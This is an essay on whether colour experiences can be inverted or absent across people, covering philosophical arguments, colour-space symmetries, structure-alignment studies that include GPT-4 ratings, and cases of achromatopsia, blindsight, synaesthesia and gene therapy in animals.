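In *Color Science and Spectrum Inversion*, the philosopher Peter Ross (1999) accepts that pigments could be swapped but denies that this would exchange red and green experiences. He says the argument for an exchange needs the further premise that a person's colour experience depends only on what happens inside the body, which he calls phenomenal internalism. Phenomenal externalism holds instead that colour experience depends on how the visual system is related to the physical properties of objects. On that view, the pseudonormal man's signal of −20 is his brain's way of registering red, much as two maps can both show a mountain correctly when one uses dark shading for high ground and the other uses it for low ground.

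Nida-Rümelin had anticipated this objection. She argued that if the same brain state were an experience of red in one man and of green in another, the two cases would differ only in the light that caused the state, and the brain has no access to that. Ross replies that this assumes what she needs to prove, because an externalist denies that the brain alone determines what a person experiences.

She answered him in the same journal, and Ross (1999), in *Color Science and Spectrum Inversion: Further Thoughts*, reports her two main points. She argued that anyone who rejects the standard description of pseudonormal vision must give scientists another theory that explains their data, and that vision scientists plainly treat the felt quality of an experience as something internal. Ross responds that externalists accept the whole opponent-process theory and need no other, and that scientists' habit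 of describing colour experience as internal gives no reason to think it is internal.

Ross is right that genetics cannot establish the exchange without internalism. But Teller's principle that identical brain states lead to identical sensations is a form of internalism, so an externalist has to reject that principle, at least when comparing different people. Finding a pseudonormal man would not settle the dispute, because both philosophers would predict the same test results and still disagree about how tomatoes look to him.

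### Which exchanges could go unnoticed?

The psychologist Stephen Palmer asked which exchanges of colours would leave behaviour unchanged. In *Consciousness and Isomorphism*, a chapter based on a 1999 article, he represents colours as points in a space, with similar colours close together. An exchange can go undetected only if it is a symmetry of that space, meaning that it moves the points around without changing any of the relations between them.

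Palmer begins with Newton's colour circle, which arranges the hues around its edge. Suppose somebody sees the rainbow backwards, with violet where others see red. This reversal is a reflection of the circle, so it preserves every distance between colours. Such a person would still say that red is more like orange than like green, although they would experience those three colours as purple, blue and yellowish green.

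Other questions would reveal the reversal. People with normal colour vision agree that some red has no trace of yellow or blue, whereas purple looks like a mixture of red and blue. The person with the reversed rainbow would find one of the purples pure and would see two colours mixed in red. Only red, green, yellow and blue can look pure, so an undetectable exchange must put each of them where one of the four was before. Eight reflections and rotations of the colour circle do this, including a full turn, which leaves every colour where it started.

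Colours also differ in lightness, which rules out more exchanges. The most vivid yellows are much lighter than the most vivid blues. If lemons looked to Ben as blueberries look to Anna, he would say that blue was lighter than yellow. Tests would miss this exchange only if black and white were also exchanged for him. Palmer concludes that three exchanges might go unnoticed: red for green; blue for yellow together with black for white; or all three pairs at once.

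Someone who experienced red and green exchanged might pass every colour test but still find English colour words strange. English has basic words for orange and purple, which mix red with yellow and with blue, but none for the mixtures of green with those colours. It also has a basic word for light red (pink) but none for light green. Palmer himself doubts that the strangeness would show, because a lifetime of using the words could overcome it.

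The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article lists other asymmetries. Dark yellow looks brown, which seems a different colour from yellow, but dark blue still looks blue. A person with blue and yellow exchanged, and black and white too, would see a pale blue sky as brown. Reds may also seem warm and blues cool for reasons unrelated to fire and ice. People can distinguish many more hues between blue and red than between blue and green. The Munsell colour system, a standard catalogue of colour samples, has five main hues at equal steps (red, yellow, green, blue and purple), which puts two steps between blue and red but one between blue and green.

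Because of that last asymmetry, a sufficiently fine discrimination test would distinguish Ben from Anna if he had exactly the same stock of colour experiences as her, with red and green exchanged. Purples would give him blue-green experiences, and he would have too few of these to match every purple Anna can tell apart. Some of those purples would therefore look the same to him.

This method would not detect a pseudonormal man, because his cones supply the usual information. If his reds and greens are exchanged, he must have a finer range of blue-greens and a coarser range of purples than anyone else. His colours would then be a mirror image of other people's, and he would have some experiences that they never have. A test could still detect him if later stages of his visual system treat red and green signals differently, for instance in determining which hues look pure.

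Sydney Shoemaker avoids the asymmetries by considering people who see only black, white and greys. Swapping dark and light in their experience might leave every relation between the shades unchanged. If he is right, two people with congenital achromatopsia could differ in this way without anyone knowing. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon reply that any possible set of colour experiences must be asymmetrical, which would rule out this swap too.

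### Palmer's limit

The argument so far has assumed that everyone has the same set of colour experiences, attached to objects in different ways, but Palmer thinks it doesn't need to. Ben's experiences could be unlike any of Anna's, and he would still give the same answers if they were related to one another as hers are. For example, his colours might all be paler than hers, but he could distinguish just as many if he were more sensitive to small differences among them. He might even give the same answers by processing information about wavelength, with no colour experience at all.

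Mathematicians call two sets of things isomorphic when the relations within one correspond exactly to the relations within the other. Palmer's "isomorphism constraint" is the conjecture that behaviour can reveal only how a person's experiences are related to each other. He compares this to three-dimensional projective geometry, where every theorem stays true if one swaps the words "point" and "plane" throughout, so one cannot tell from the theorems which things the words refer to.

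The constraint supports a firmer conclusion about difference than about sameness in colour blindness. Palmer says that a protanope and a trichromat certainly have different colour experiences of the same things, because the relations among their colours differ. Two protanopes, or two trichromats, may or may not have the same experiences. To be certain of the difference, we must assume that people's judgments follow their experience. That is fairly safe for a protanope, whose cones lose the information needed to tell some colours apart before it can affect experience, but it still doesn't establish which hues he sees.

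One reply is that experiences cannot differ if all their relations are the same. Harrison (1999), in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, argues that nobody can coherently specify a case where they do, so such a case is not even logically possible. A related view is that a difference nobody could detect is meaningless. *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999) instead argues that a colour experience also depends on its relations to things outside the colour space, such as the warmth of red. The more of these relations there are, the fewer exchanges of colour experiences could preserve them all.

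Palmer thinks researchers might learn a little more from biology than from behaviour if they changed one person's vision and asked what was different. He imagines a drug, "invertacillin", that swaps the pigments in a person's L and M cones. Somebody who took it would presumably report that blood now looked green and grass red. If biologists then found people born with their pigments swapped in the same way, they could infer that those people's reds and greens were exchanged, and anyone curious could take the drug to see what that was like.

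The inference depends on knowing every biological factor that affects colour experience, and Palmer considers the chance of doing this "vanishingly small". It also depends on internalism, the view that a person's experience depends only on what happens inside them. Ross could accept that the drug would make blood look green to an adult but deny that it looks green to a man born with the same signals, if what a signal registers depends on the objects that have caused it throughout a person's life.

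### Judging colours and judging their names

According to Palmer's argument, behaviour could reveal at most the similarity structure of a person's colour experience, which is the pattern of likenesses and differences among their colours. This structure is hard to measure because people know a great deal about colours they have never seen.

In *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, Shepard and Cooper (1992) asked people to rank all 36 pairs of nine hues by similarity, sometimes showing them the colours and sometimes only the names. They used multidimensional scaling to turn each set of rankings into a map. With the names alone, the rankings of everyone with any colour vision, including the colour-blind participants, produced Newton's colour circle. With the colours themselves, the trichromats' circle stayed the same, but the colour-blind participants' circle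 collapsed along the red-green dimension.

The collapse is like squeezing a circle from the sides until it becomes a vertical line. The circle has yellow at the top, blue at the bottom, red on the right and green on the left. When it is squeezed, orange and yellowish green, from the upper right and upper left, meet a little below yellow, and red and green meet in the middle. One would expect this pattern from someone whose colours vary only between yellow and blue.

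A colour-blind person can know that red is unlike green without seeing much difference between them. One of Shepard and Cooper's participants was a rod monochromat, a person whose daylight vision depends entirely on rods, yet this person's similarity rankings of colour names roughly matched those of people with normal vision. A normal map built from such rankings is therefore poor evidence that somebody has normal colour experience, or any at all.

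### Aligning colours without labels

Most comparisons of two people's colour maps assume that the point for red on one map corresponds to the point for red on the other. Locke's case puts that assumption in doubt. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, removed the labels and used a computer to match two maps using only the distances between points within each.

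For example, suppose one person rates the difference between colours on a scale from 0 (most similar) to 7 (most different), giving red and orange 2, orange and green 6, and red and green 7. A second person's colours are labelled only X, Y and Z, with X and Z rated 2, X and Y 6, and Y and Z 7. The computer tries matching each label to a colour, subtracts each of the second person's ratings from the first person's rating of the corresponding pair, squares the differences and adds them up.

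| Red, orange and green matched with | Differences in distance | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Z, X, Y | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| X, Z, Y | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| Z, Y, X | 5, 0, 5 | 50 |

The first row is the best match, so Z corresponds to red. Confusing red with its neighbour orange adds a little mismatch, whereas confusing orange with green adds a lot. Three colours have six possible matchings, but 93 have more than 10 to the power of 144. Kawakita and colleagues therefore used Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, which assigns each possible pairing a probability and adjusts the probabilities to reduce the mismatch. This method can settle on a poor solution, so they ran it from 200 starting points and kept the best result. They restored the labels only after that, to see how many colours were paired with their counterparts.

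The ratings came from an online experiment in which participants saw two coloured discs for a quarter of a second and rated how different they looked. After removing inattentive participants, the team had 426 people with typical colour vision. Of 548 people who said they were colour-blind, 257 passed the checks, which included an online version of the Ishihara test. The test had some plates that only people with normal red-green vision should be able to read, and others that anyone should be able to read, to catch people pretending to be colour-blind.

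Each person rated at most 162 of the 4,371 possible colour pairs, too few to map one person's colours, so the team combined ratings into groups of 128 people and compared groups with no members in common. They repeated each comparison with 20 random selections of people.

| Groups compared | Same colour is the best match | Among the best three | Among the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two typical groups | 51% | 83% | 94% |
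| Two colour-blind groups | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| One typical, one colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Matching at random | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The typical groups' results are directly relevant to Palmer's symmetries. If the colour space were perfectly symmetrical between red and green, a matching that swapped reds and greens would fit as well as the correct one, and the computer should have chosen the swapped matching about half the time. Instead, the correct colour was among the best five matches 94% of the time on average, and the scores were well above chance in all 20 comparisons. The ratings must therefore contain asymmetries large enough to distinguish reds from greens.

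This is evidence against swapped colour experiences among people who have the same set of experiences. It cannot rule out mirror-image pseudonormal vision, because a man with it would give every pair of discs the usual rating. By Piantanida's estimate, there would probably be no such man among the 426 participants, and group averages would hide him if there were. Kawakita and colleagues calculate that aligning individuals rather than groups would take more than 4,000 ratings from each person, which they plan to collect.

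### What a failed alignment means

Kawakita and colleagues suggest that if two people's structures cannot be aligned, the people must have different experiences. Their colour-blind groups rated reds and greens as much more alike than the typical groups did, so the groups did differ. But the near-random score in the mixed comparisons is a bad measure of the size of that difference, because the team's simulations showed that structures with a correlation of about 0.7 can align almost perfectly or hardly at all. In the example the paper describes in detail, the two groups' ratings had a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

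The groups also did slightly different tasks. Typical participants rated differences from 0 to 7, while colour-blind participants used a scale from −4 to +4 with no zero. The position of the discs also differed between groups, and everyone used their own uncalibrated screen. These details probably don't explain why reds and greens came out close together for the colour-blind groups, but they could have made the alignment worse. Most of the colour-blind participants were probably anomalous trichromats, so the result cannot show what protanopes or deuteranopes see.

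An earlier paper, *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024), gives another reason for caution. The researchers compared the same human ratings with those of two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave the models pairs of hex codes, the six-character codes that set how much red, green and blue a screen shows, rather than the colours themselves, and asked for ratings on the same 0-to-7 scale. They also calculated the differences between the colours in two standard colour spaces, RGB and LAB.

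| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Same colour is the best match |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.8% |
| Colour-blind people | 7.5% |
| RGB | 5.4% |
| LAB | 4.3% |
| Matching at random | 1.1% |

LAB aligned less well with typical people's ratings than the colour-blind participants' ratings did, although colour scientists designed it to approximate the differences that people with normal vision see. Its distances correlated at 0.71 with the typical ratings, not far below GPT-4's 0.77. A structure can therefore describe typical colour vision reasonably well and still fail to align with typical people's ratings. The closeness of reds and greens in colour-blind people's ratings is better evidence of a difference in their experience than the overall failure to align.

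GPT-4's score of 91.4% is not comparable with the 51% for two groups of typical people, because the 2024 analysis averaged the ratings of all 426 typical participants, which removes much of the random variation that remains in groups of 128. GPT-4's result was only slightly lower when the researchers gave a version of the model colour patches instead of codes.

### Does the same structure mean the same experience?

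The philosopher Keith Allen, who led the interviews with colour-blind people in York, wrote *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* in response to press coverage of research by members of the same team. The coverage presented the research as the strongest evidence yet that people share the same experiences of colour. Allen objects that language models can produce a similarity structure that matches a normal person's, and it does not follow that they consciously experience colours. If a shared structure is not enough to show that there is any experience, it cannot be enough to show that two experiences are the same.

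Kawakita and colleagues agree with this much in their 2025 paper. They say that matching structures are necessary for having the same experiences but may not be sufficient, and they themselves mention GPT-4 as a warning. Allen's objection therefore applies more to the coverage of the paper than to the paper itself.

People differ from GPT-4 in that we already have good reason to think they have experiences. That deals with the possibility that they experience nothing, but the objection also applies to Ben and Anna, who both have colour experience. GPT-4 also makes it easier to see how a person could give normal ratings without normal experience, because, like Shepard and Cooper's rod monochromat, it shows how much of the structure of colour can be learned from other people's words.

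For colour-blind participants, the same point strengthens the evidence. Shepard and Cooper found that these participants could also produce a normal colour circle from colour words. When they nevertheless rate a red disc and a green disc as similar, they are going against what they have learned, most likely because the discs look similar to them.

Allen also argues that if colours are what they are because of their relations, a person who sees red differently must see every other colour at least slightly differently, since each has some relation to red. A protanope's yellow could not then be quite the same as a trichromat's, because a trichromat's yellow lies between a vivid red and a vivid green and the protanope's does not. The standard reduction view, on which the two people see the same yellow, would be false for reasons unrelated to cones or channels. Anyone who wants to keep that view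 has to accept that a colour experience has some character apart from its relations, and then two people whose colour experiences have the same relations could differ in that character.

### Shared responses in the brain

Brain scans let researchers compare people without relying on anyone's judgments. In 2025 Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels of the University of Tübingen used fMRI to record how the visual areas of the brain responded to colours. They scanned 15 people with normal colour vision, according to Technology Networks' *Do we all see red the same way*. Researchers could already tell from a scan which colour a person was looking at, but only after training a computer on earlier scans of the same person. Bannert and Bartels trained the computer on some people's scans and then used it on scans of other people.

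According to Scimex's *Colours spark the same response in different people's brains*, the method successfully predicted both the colour and the brightness of what the new participants were seeing. The University of Tübingen's *Signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing* reports that each visual area has its own spatial pattern of responses to colour, which is consistent from person to person.

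If experience depends only on the brain, this result is modest evidence that people with normal vision have similar colour experiences, because it makes large differences in their colour signals less likely. The evidence is only modest because a computer can tell red from green in a new brain even if that brain differs in many other ways from those it was trained on. Bannert himself says that the study can't show that one person's red looks the same as another's.

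The method could be more informative if a geneticist found a man who seemed to have swapped pigments. Researchers could train the computer on people with the usual pigments, then scan him while he looked at a tomato. If the computer predicted red, his visual system had probably adjusted to the swap as it developed, and researchers would have little reason to think his colours were swapped. If it predicted green, his red-green signals would be reversed. Nida-Rümelin would then conclude that tomatoes look green to him, but Ross could still reply that reversed signals are how this man sees red.

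## Can people tell colours apart without experiencing them, or experience colours their eyes cannot detect?

Protanopes confuse colours because their cones never register the difference. After some kinds of brain damage, the cones still register the difference and the patient can respond to it, yet says everything looks grey. One colour-blind man reportedly experienced colours he had never seen in the world. If these cases are genuine, people can tell colours apart without experiencing them, and can experience colours their eyes cannot detect.

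### Patient M.S.

In 1970 a 22-year-old man known as M.S. suffered brain damage, probably from viral encephalitis. Chadwick, Heywood and colleagues (2019), in *Translucence perception is not dependent on cortical areas critical for processing colour*, report that he lost his colour vision and the left half of his visual field, and has trouble recognising faces and objects. He can still read an eye chart normally. The damage affects the lingual and fusiform gyri on both sides of the brain, which are folds on its underside near the back. Damage there is the usual cause of cerebral achromatopsia.

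M.S. scored 1,245 on the Farnsworth-Munsell 100-Hue test in an early session and 1,268 more than three decades later. Putting the caps in random order would give a score of about 1,200, while people of his age with normal vision score between 170 and 195. Other patients with cerebral achromatopsia have averaged 582, so his loss is unusually complete. But John Mollon and others established in 1980 that all three of his cone types work.

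M.S. can nevertheless use colour differences to see shapes. In experiments that Charles Heywood, Alan Cowey and others published in 1994, he looked for coloured targets on a chequerboard of greys. The philosopher Akins (2001), in *More Than Mere Coloring*, describes these results:

| Lightness differences between the grey squares | Target | Did M.S. find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Small | One pale red square | No |
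| Small | One vivid red square | Yes |
| Large | One vivid red square | No |
| Large | A cross made of pale green squares | Yes |

He could trace the cross with a finger and point to its separate squares, but he could not find a square of the same size and paleness when it was shown alone.

Other tasks suggest that M.S. relies on edges. In *The Paradox of Colour Constancy*, the philosopher Will Davies describes one in which M.S. could tell a row of equally bright squares arranged by hue from a row in random order. M.S. said he was looking for an edge between squares that otherwise looked identical to him. Some patients with cerebral achromatopsia can read Ishihara plates from two metres away, though not from normal reading distance. At two metres the dots blur together, which leaves the colour border around the figure as the main outline. The patients can name and trace the figure, but the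 dots look to them like random greys.

In 1998 Anya Hurlbert and others showed M.S. pairs of coloured patches on plain backgrounds and asked whether the two displays were the same. The patches in a pair either contrasted equally with their backgrounds or did not, with no brightness differences to help him. He was right 69% of the time for red-green contrasts (chance was 50%). When the researchers replaced the plain backgrounds with patchworks of many colours, he could no longer do the task. In *Chromatic edges, surfaces and constancies in cerebral achromatopsia* (2004), Kentridge, Heywood and Cowey concluded that M.S. still registers the colour contrast at each edge but cannot combine the edges across a scene, and that this loss is closely related to his lack of colour experience.

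The best evidence that edges matter comes from a study that removed them. Cowey, Alexander and colleagues (2008), in *Pupillary responses to coloured and contourless displays in total cerebral achromatopsia*, measured two patients' pupils as coloured patterns appeared. Their pupils responded to patterns with sharp borders, even when flickering brightness masked the patterns, but not to patterns whose colours faded gradually into the background. The patients often couldn't see these blurred patterns, even though the colours were strong. People with normal vision responded to both kinds.

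### Does M.S. lack colour experience or fail to recognise it?

Chadwick and colleagues stress that patients like M.S. consciously see a figure, rather than guess at its shape, even when only its colour distinguishes it from the background. So something in M.S.'s experience must differ between the figure and its surroundings, and it is hard to say what that could be if he sees only greys.

Akins suggests that normal colour experience has several strands, which people never notice separately because they always occur together. M.S. may have kept some of them, and may call his world grey because he doesn't recognise what remains as colour. Akins also considers whether vivid red looks dark grey to him. That would explain why he could find a red square among similar greys and lost it among strongly contrasting ones. But the pale green cross, which he could find among the contrasting greys, should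 then have disappeared too.

Davies proposes that M.S. experiences colour contrast only at the edges of things. The border between a red square and a grey one would look different to him from a border between light and dark grey, although neither square would look coloured. This fits measurements of colour contrast. People with normal vision need about the same amount of contrast to see that two adjoining areas differ in colour as to see the edge between them. In cerebral achromatopsia, people need more contrast for both, but the increase is much larger for seeing the colour difference.

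M.S. might instead see incomplete colours, which lack one of the usual dimensions of hue, saturation and lightness, or alien colours, an idea Davies attributes to the philosopher Fiona Macpherson (2015). Davies finds both suggestions implausible but admits that nobody can rule them out. The pupil study counts against them, because a patient who saw any kind of colour spread across a surface should still see a strongly coloured patch when its border is blurred. The edge account therefore has the most support. It may not be very different from Akins's, since the distinctive way coloured things look at their edges could be one of her strands. Whether to call that colour experience is partly a matter of definition, but on either account M.S. doesn't see a tomato as red.

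M.S. also fails the hue test, which requires no colour names. This counts against the sceptical view that he sees colours as he always did and has lost only the ability to recognise or report them. Patients do give strange answers about colour, though. Akins mentions one who called a banana green, reasoning that most plants are green.

People who lose colour in only half of the visual field provide better evidence against the sceptic. The review *Assessing higher-order visual functions* recommends moving a coloured object from the affected half into the normal half, where its colour will suddenly stand out. Like someone with one colour-blind eye, the patient can compare normal and abnormal colour vision. A general inability to recognise or name colours can't explain the difference, because the patient can do both on the normal side. Such comparisons make it likely that this kind of damage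 changes how things look. But they aren't infallible, since *Cerebral trauma-induced dyschromatopsia in the left hemifield* mentions patients who were unaware of their colour loss.

It is also unclear why M.S. sees no colours. Heywood and Kentridge (2003), in *Achromatopsia, color vision and cortex*, describe other brain-damaged patients who still experience hue but cannot separate the colour of a surface from the colour of the lighting. If the early visual areas of the cortex are enough for those patients to experience hue, it is hard to see why the same areas, when intact, are not enough in cerebral achromatopsia.

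M.S. may move his eyes in response to colours he cannot report. Heywood, Kentridge and Cowey (1998), in *Cortical Color Blindness is Not “Blindsight for Color”*, asked him to find the odd colour in a display. He could not say where it was, but he was surprisingly good at moving his eyes to it. They also tested whether colour unconsciously influenced how quickly he identified letters, and found no effect.

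The eye movements suggest that a colour difference M.S. cannot report still affects his brain, so his failed tests alone don't establish that two colours look the same to him. The conclusion that he lacks normal colour experience depends at least as much on his own description and on reports from patients with half-field losses. Inferring normal colour experience from a passed test is even less safe, because M.S. can pass a test that depends entirely on colour differences without seeing the colours.

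### Guessing wavelengths in blindsight

Damage to the primary visual cortex (V1) usually leaves people blind in part of the visual field. Some of these patients can still respond to things in the blind area that they say they cannot see, an ability that the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues named "blindsight" in 1974. When pressed to guess, they may point to a light, or say which way it moved, with surprising accuracy.

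Researchers disagreed for years about whether blindsight extends to colour. *Wavelength sensitivity in blindsight* (1989) tested how well patients could detect lights of different wavelengths in the blind area, and the pattern suggested that the visual system still compared signals from different cones there. Later work found that some patients can tell wavelengths apart by guessing, though they report no experience of colour.

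One patient, whose right V1 surgeons had removed, told colours apart in a different way from M.S. In *Color contrast processing in human striate cortex*, Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz showed him pairs of coloured patches on a background whose colour changed gradually. Against this background, two identical patches can look different to someone with normal vision because they contrast differently with their surroundings. The patient ignored the contrast and compared the wavelengths. M.S. relies on contrast, so the two men probably use different parts of the visual system to tell colours apart.

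Blindsight patients may deny seeing something because they are cautious, so even blindsight, which seems to be a clear case of discrimination without experience, may not be one. Suppose a faint light slightly increases the activity in a patient's visual system, and the patient says "I saw it" only when the activity is unusually high. On a standard model of detection, the patient could report the light only 16% of the times it appeared, yet be right 76% of the time when forced to choose which of two moments contained it. An experimenter might then mistake the patient's reluctance to say yes for a lack of awareness.

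In *Type-2 Blindsight*, Foley and Kentridge report that this kind of caution might explain the results with moving stimuli but cannot fully explain those with stationary ones. They add that many patients have some awareness of strong or sudden stimuli in the blind area, though patients often deny that this is really seeing. One compared the experience to a black shadow against a black background. In *What is it like to have type-2 blindsight?*, Kentridge argues that even the abilities that involve no awareness are not just normal vision without consciousness.

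A correct guess about wavelength shows that information about wavelength can guide a choice without producing an experience the patient will acknowledge. An experimenter who asked only what colour the light was would record a complete failure and miss the discrimination. But if Kentridge is right, the correct guess doesn't mean that the patient's brain processes colour normally and merely keeps the result out of consciousness.

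### Colours that never came from the eyes

People with synaesthesia have an extra experience when they see, hear or think of something. For some, each number has its own colour, so a printed 2 might always seem red. In 2001 the neuroscientists V. S. Ramachandran and Edward Hubbard described a colour-blind man with this kind of synaesthesia. He said numbers evoked colours he never saw in the world, which he called "Martian colours".

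Ramachandran and Hubbard thought synaesthesia occurs when a brain area that recognises numbers activates a neighbouring area that processes colour. A defect in the cones would not prevent this, because the signal would start in the brain. If they were right, the man's brain could produce colours his eyes had never been able to trigger.

His report has an advantage over a dichromat's claim to see red because he was comparing two of his own experiences. He could notice that the number colours were unlike anything he saw around him without knowing what trichromats call them. But for the same reason, nobody can tell whether they were the reds and greens that trichromats see or something else.

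The evidence is very thin, because it is one man's description and could not be checked in the usual way. Researchers normally ask synaesthetes to choose their colours from a palette, then repeat the test months later to see whether the answers stay the same. This man could hardly choose a colour that no light on a screen could make him see. The severity of his colour blindness also matters, because an anomalous trichromat who had seen only weak reds might experience a stronger red with a number and think it was a new colour.

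Later research has cast doubt on how much synaesthetic colours resemble seen ones. *Synaesthetic colours do not camouflage form in visual search* (2008) raises the possibility that the link between a number and a colour is only a verbal association, as when someone hears "Queen" and thinks of "Elizabeth". Earlier experiments had seemed to show that synaesthetes find certain numbers unusually quickly because the colours make them stand out. Synaesthetes who knew about this effect might have tried harder, so the 2008 experiment included a condition in which their colours should have made the search harder. The synaesthetes did no better than other people when the colours should have helped, and no worse when they should have interfered.

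Synaesthetes may still have colour experiences despite that result, since an experience might come too late to affect a quick search. But the result does make one man's unusual colours a weak basis for any general conclusion, and careful measurements of colour-blind synaesthetes are still scarce.

If his report is accurate, it refutes one step in the argument from failed tests. A dichromat could have experienced red in some other way even if two lights look the same to them and no light ever looks red, so a test with lights can show at most which experiences lights produce.

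### Knut Nordby

The Norwegian vision scientist Knut Nordby (1942–2005) had congenital achromatopsia, as did his brother and sister. He wrote in *Vision in a Complete Achromat* that his retinas contained either no cones or too few to contribute measurably to his sight. He saw red as nearly black, blues and greens as middling greys, and yellow as a light grey. He knew the physics of light and the physiology of the eye thoroughly, but wrote that "nothing of this can help me to understand the true nature of colours".

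As a child he sorted his toy blocks by lightness, putting red with black and green with blue. A family friend thought his parents had neglected to teach him colour names and tried to teach him herself, but eventually admitted that he couldn't see the differences. To avoid being teased, he memorised the colours of his clothes and learned rules, for example that very dark glass is usually cobalt blue.

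Nordby could sometimes tell colours apart without seeing them as colours. At his first school, the teacher put up cards with the vowels in red and the consonants in black. He could see no difference between them until the electric lights went on one dark autumn morning, when the vowels turned dark grey and the consonants stayed black. The electric light probably contained more of the long wavelengths that red ink reflects. From then on he used changes of lighting to identify colours, and at about 14 he found he could also do this by looking through a red plastic salad bowl.

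He could also read some Ishihara plates without using colour. When he tilted a plate, some of the inks looked shinier than others, and the pattern of shine revealed the number. Covering the plate with glossy transparent film made this impossible. A few other people with achromatopsia showed him the same trick, wrongly believing it meant they had a trace of colour vision.

Tests of congenital achromatopsia are hard to keep free of such clues. In *A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia*, 12 untreated patients detected the strongest of a set of patterns that rods were not supposed to distinguish, apparently because the screen colours were imperfect. Bjørn and Ulf Stabell took particular care to remove such clues when they measured the vision of their colleague Nordby. During the measurements, Nordby suspected that he could detect slight differences between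 hues, perhaps because the instrument's lenses focused them at different distances. He spent the rest of the day trying every trick he could think of, but the Stabells countered each one and he never did better than chance.

Nordby's is the strongest case for a total lack of colour experience because several kinds of evidence agree. Rods all contain the same pigment, so a person who sees only with rods cannot separate wavelength from brightness, whatever they report. Doctors can also check the cones by recording the retina's electrical response to light, and *Oscillatory Potentials in Achromatopsia as a Tool for Understanding Cone Retinal Functions* reports that cone responses are missing in people with achromatopsia. Nordby knew, as an expert, which clues can mislead a test, and his descriptions closely matched those of other people with complete achromatopsia. What he saw also never seemed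 "dirty" or "washed out" to him, as it did to an artist who lost his colour vision after a head injury and could remember what he was missing.

Even so, the evidence does not directly show that he saw greys. Nordby was careful to say that he saw the world in shades "that colour-normals describe as black, white and grey". He compared his vision to a black-and-white film, but he usually couldn't tell colour pictures from black-and-white ones. The comparison therefore shows only that the two kinds of picture looked alike to him, as they would if he saw everything in shades of blue.

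There is one good reason to think that Nordby did see greys. As he points out, people with normal vision stop seeing colours when it is dark enough that only their rods are working, and they can compare what they see then with what they saw by day. If similar signals produce similar experiences (a linking proposition like Teller's), his world probably looked much as a dimly lit one does to them. But their brains had received cone signals all their lives and his had not, which weakens the argument.

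Nordby's case also depends on his having had no other source of colour experience, such as dreams or synaesthesia. He mentions none, and his remark about never understanding colour suggests he knew of none. Someone who had never seen a colour in the world might not recognise one in a dream, but there is no positive reason to think Nordby had such an experience.

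## Does gaining a new colour discrimination bring a new colour experience?

Knut Nordby had nothing to compare his greys with, because he had the same kind of vision all his life. Someone who gained a new cone signal could compare how the world looked before and after. Researchers have given such signals to mice, monkeys and people. The animals gained clear new discriminations but could not describe what they saw. The people, who could describe it, gained much less.

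### Mice with a human pigment

Mice have two cone pigments and cannot tell red from green, according to *Cone Opsins and Inherited Retinal Disease*. In 2007 a team led by Gerald Jacobs and Jeremy Nathans reported on mice with the gene for the human L pigment on the X chromosome. National Geographic's *Said the Mouse to the Other Mouse* explains that a male has only one X chromosome and so inherited either the human gene or the mouse's own M gene. A female could inherit one of each, which gave her three pigments in all.

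The team trained mice to pick the differently coloured panel out of three. According to Review of Optometry, the altered mice chose correctly 80% of the time, and unaltered mice a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing. UC Santa Barbara's *Genetic Modification Enables Mice to See New Colors* reports that the senior authors concluded that the mammalian brain can upgrade its colour vision almost instantly. They also thought the new pigment had added a dimension to the animals' sensory experience.

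Walter Makous objected in a published comment that a new discrimination need not be new colour vision, and the team defended its conclusion. Part of the disagreement is about what "colour vision" means. Researchers who study animals often define it as the ability to tell lights apart by wavelength, whatever their brightness, and by that definition the mice had gained new colour vision. That doesn't establish whether the odd panel looked to them like a new colour.

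A mouse could pass the test without seeing any new hue. Suppose a grey panel produces a response of 40 both in cones with the mouse M pigment and in cones with the human pigment, while a red panel produces 40 in the mouse-pigment cones and 60 in the human-pigment cones. The retina's response to the grey panel is then even, while its response to the red panel is speckled, with 40s and 60s side by side. If the mouse's brain treats all these cones as the same type, the red panel might just look grainier, and the mouse could learn to choose it by its graininess.

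*Unsupervised Learning of Cone Spectral Classes from Natural Images* similarly argues that better discrimination, in both the mice and the monkeys studied after them, doesn't necessarily mean that the brain has added a dimension to its representation of colour. But the brain might learn to add one, because correlations between cones' responses to natural scenes contain enough information to sort the cones into types.

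### Two monkeys called Dalton and Sam

Male squirrel monkeys are all red-green dichromats because, as BioEd Online explains, they have only one X chromosome and so only one version of the pigment gene. In 2009 Katherine Mancuso, Jay Neitz and others reported that they had injected two adult males, Sam and Dalton, with a virus carrying the human L pigment gene. According to National Geographic's *Gene therapy gives full colour vision to colour-blind monkeys*, between 15% and 30% of each animal's M cones began to make the L pigment as well.

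The test resembled an Ishihara plate. The monkeys saw three groups of dots, two grey and one coloured, and earned a sip of juice by touching the coloured group. Ophthalmology Times reports that the team used 16 hues and varied their saturation to measure how strong a colour had to be for each monkey to find it. Before treatment, the monkeys repeatedly failed to find the dots in certain reds and greens. The new pigment first appeared about nine weeks after the injection and was more plentiful by 20 weeks. Around that time, the monkeys began to find the red and green dots, and they could still find them two years later.

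Science News' *Monkeys get full color vision* reports that the monkeys' new ability appeared as soon as their eyes made the pigment, although earlier experiments had led researchers to expect failure. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had shown that kittens which could not use one eye early in life never developed normal two-eyed vision, so an adult brain might have no use for a signal it had never received. The monkeys' quick change left little time for the brain to rewire, and Discover reports the team's view that existing circuits had adapted to the pigment. For example, a nerve cell that already compared S cones with M cones would respond differently to red light once some of those M cones contained the L pigment, without making any new connection.

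This explains how adult monkeys could gain the discrimination so quickly, but it makes their experience harder to guess. If they used circuits they already had, Sam might have seen no new hues, only familiar ones in places where he had not seen them before.

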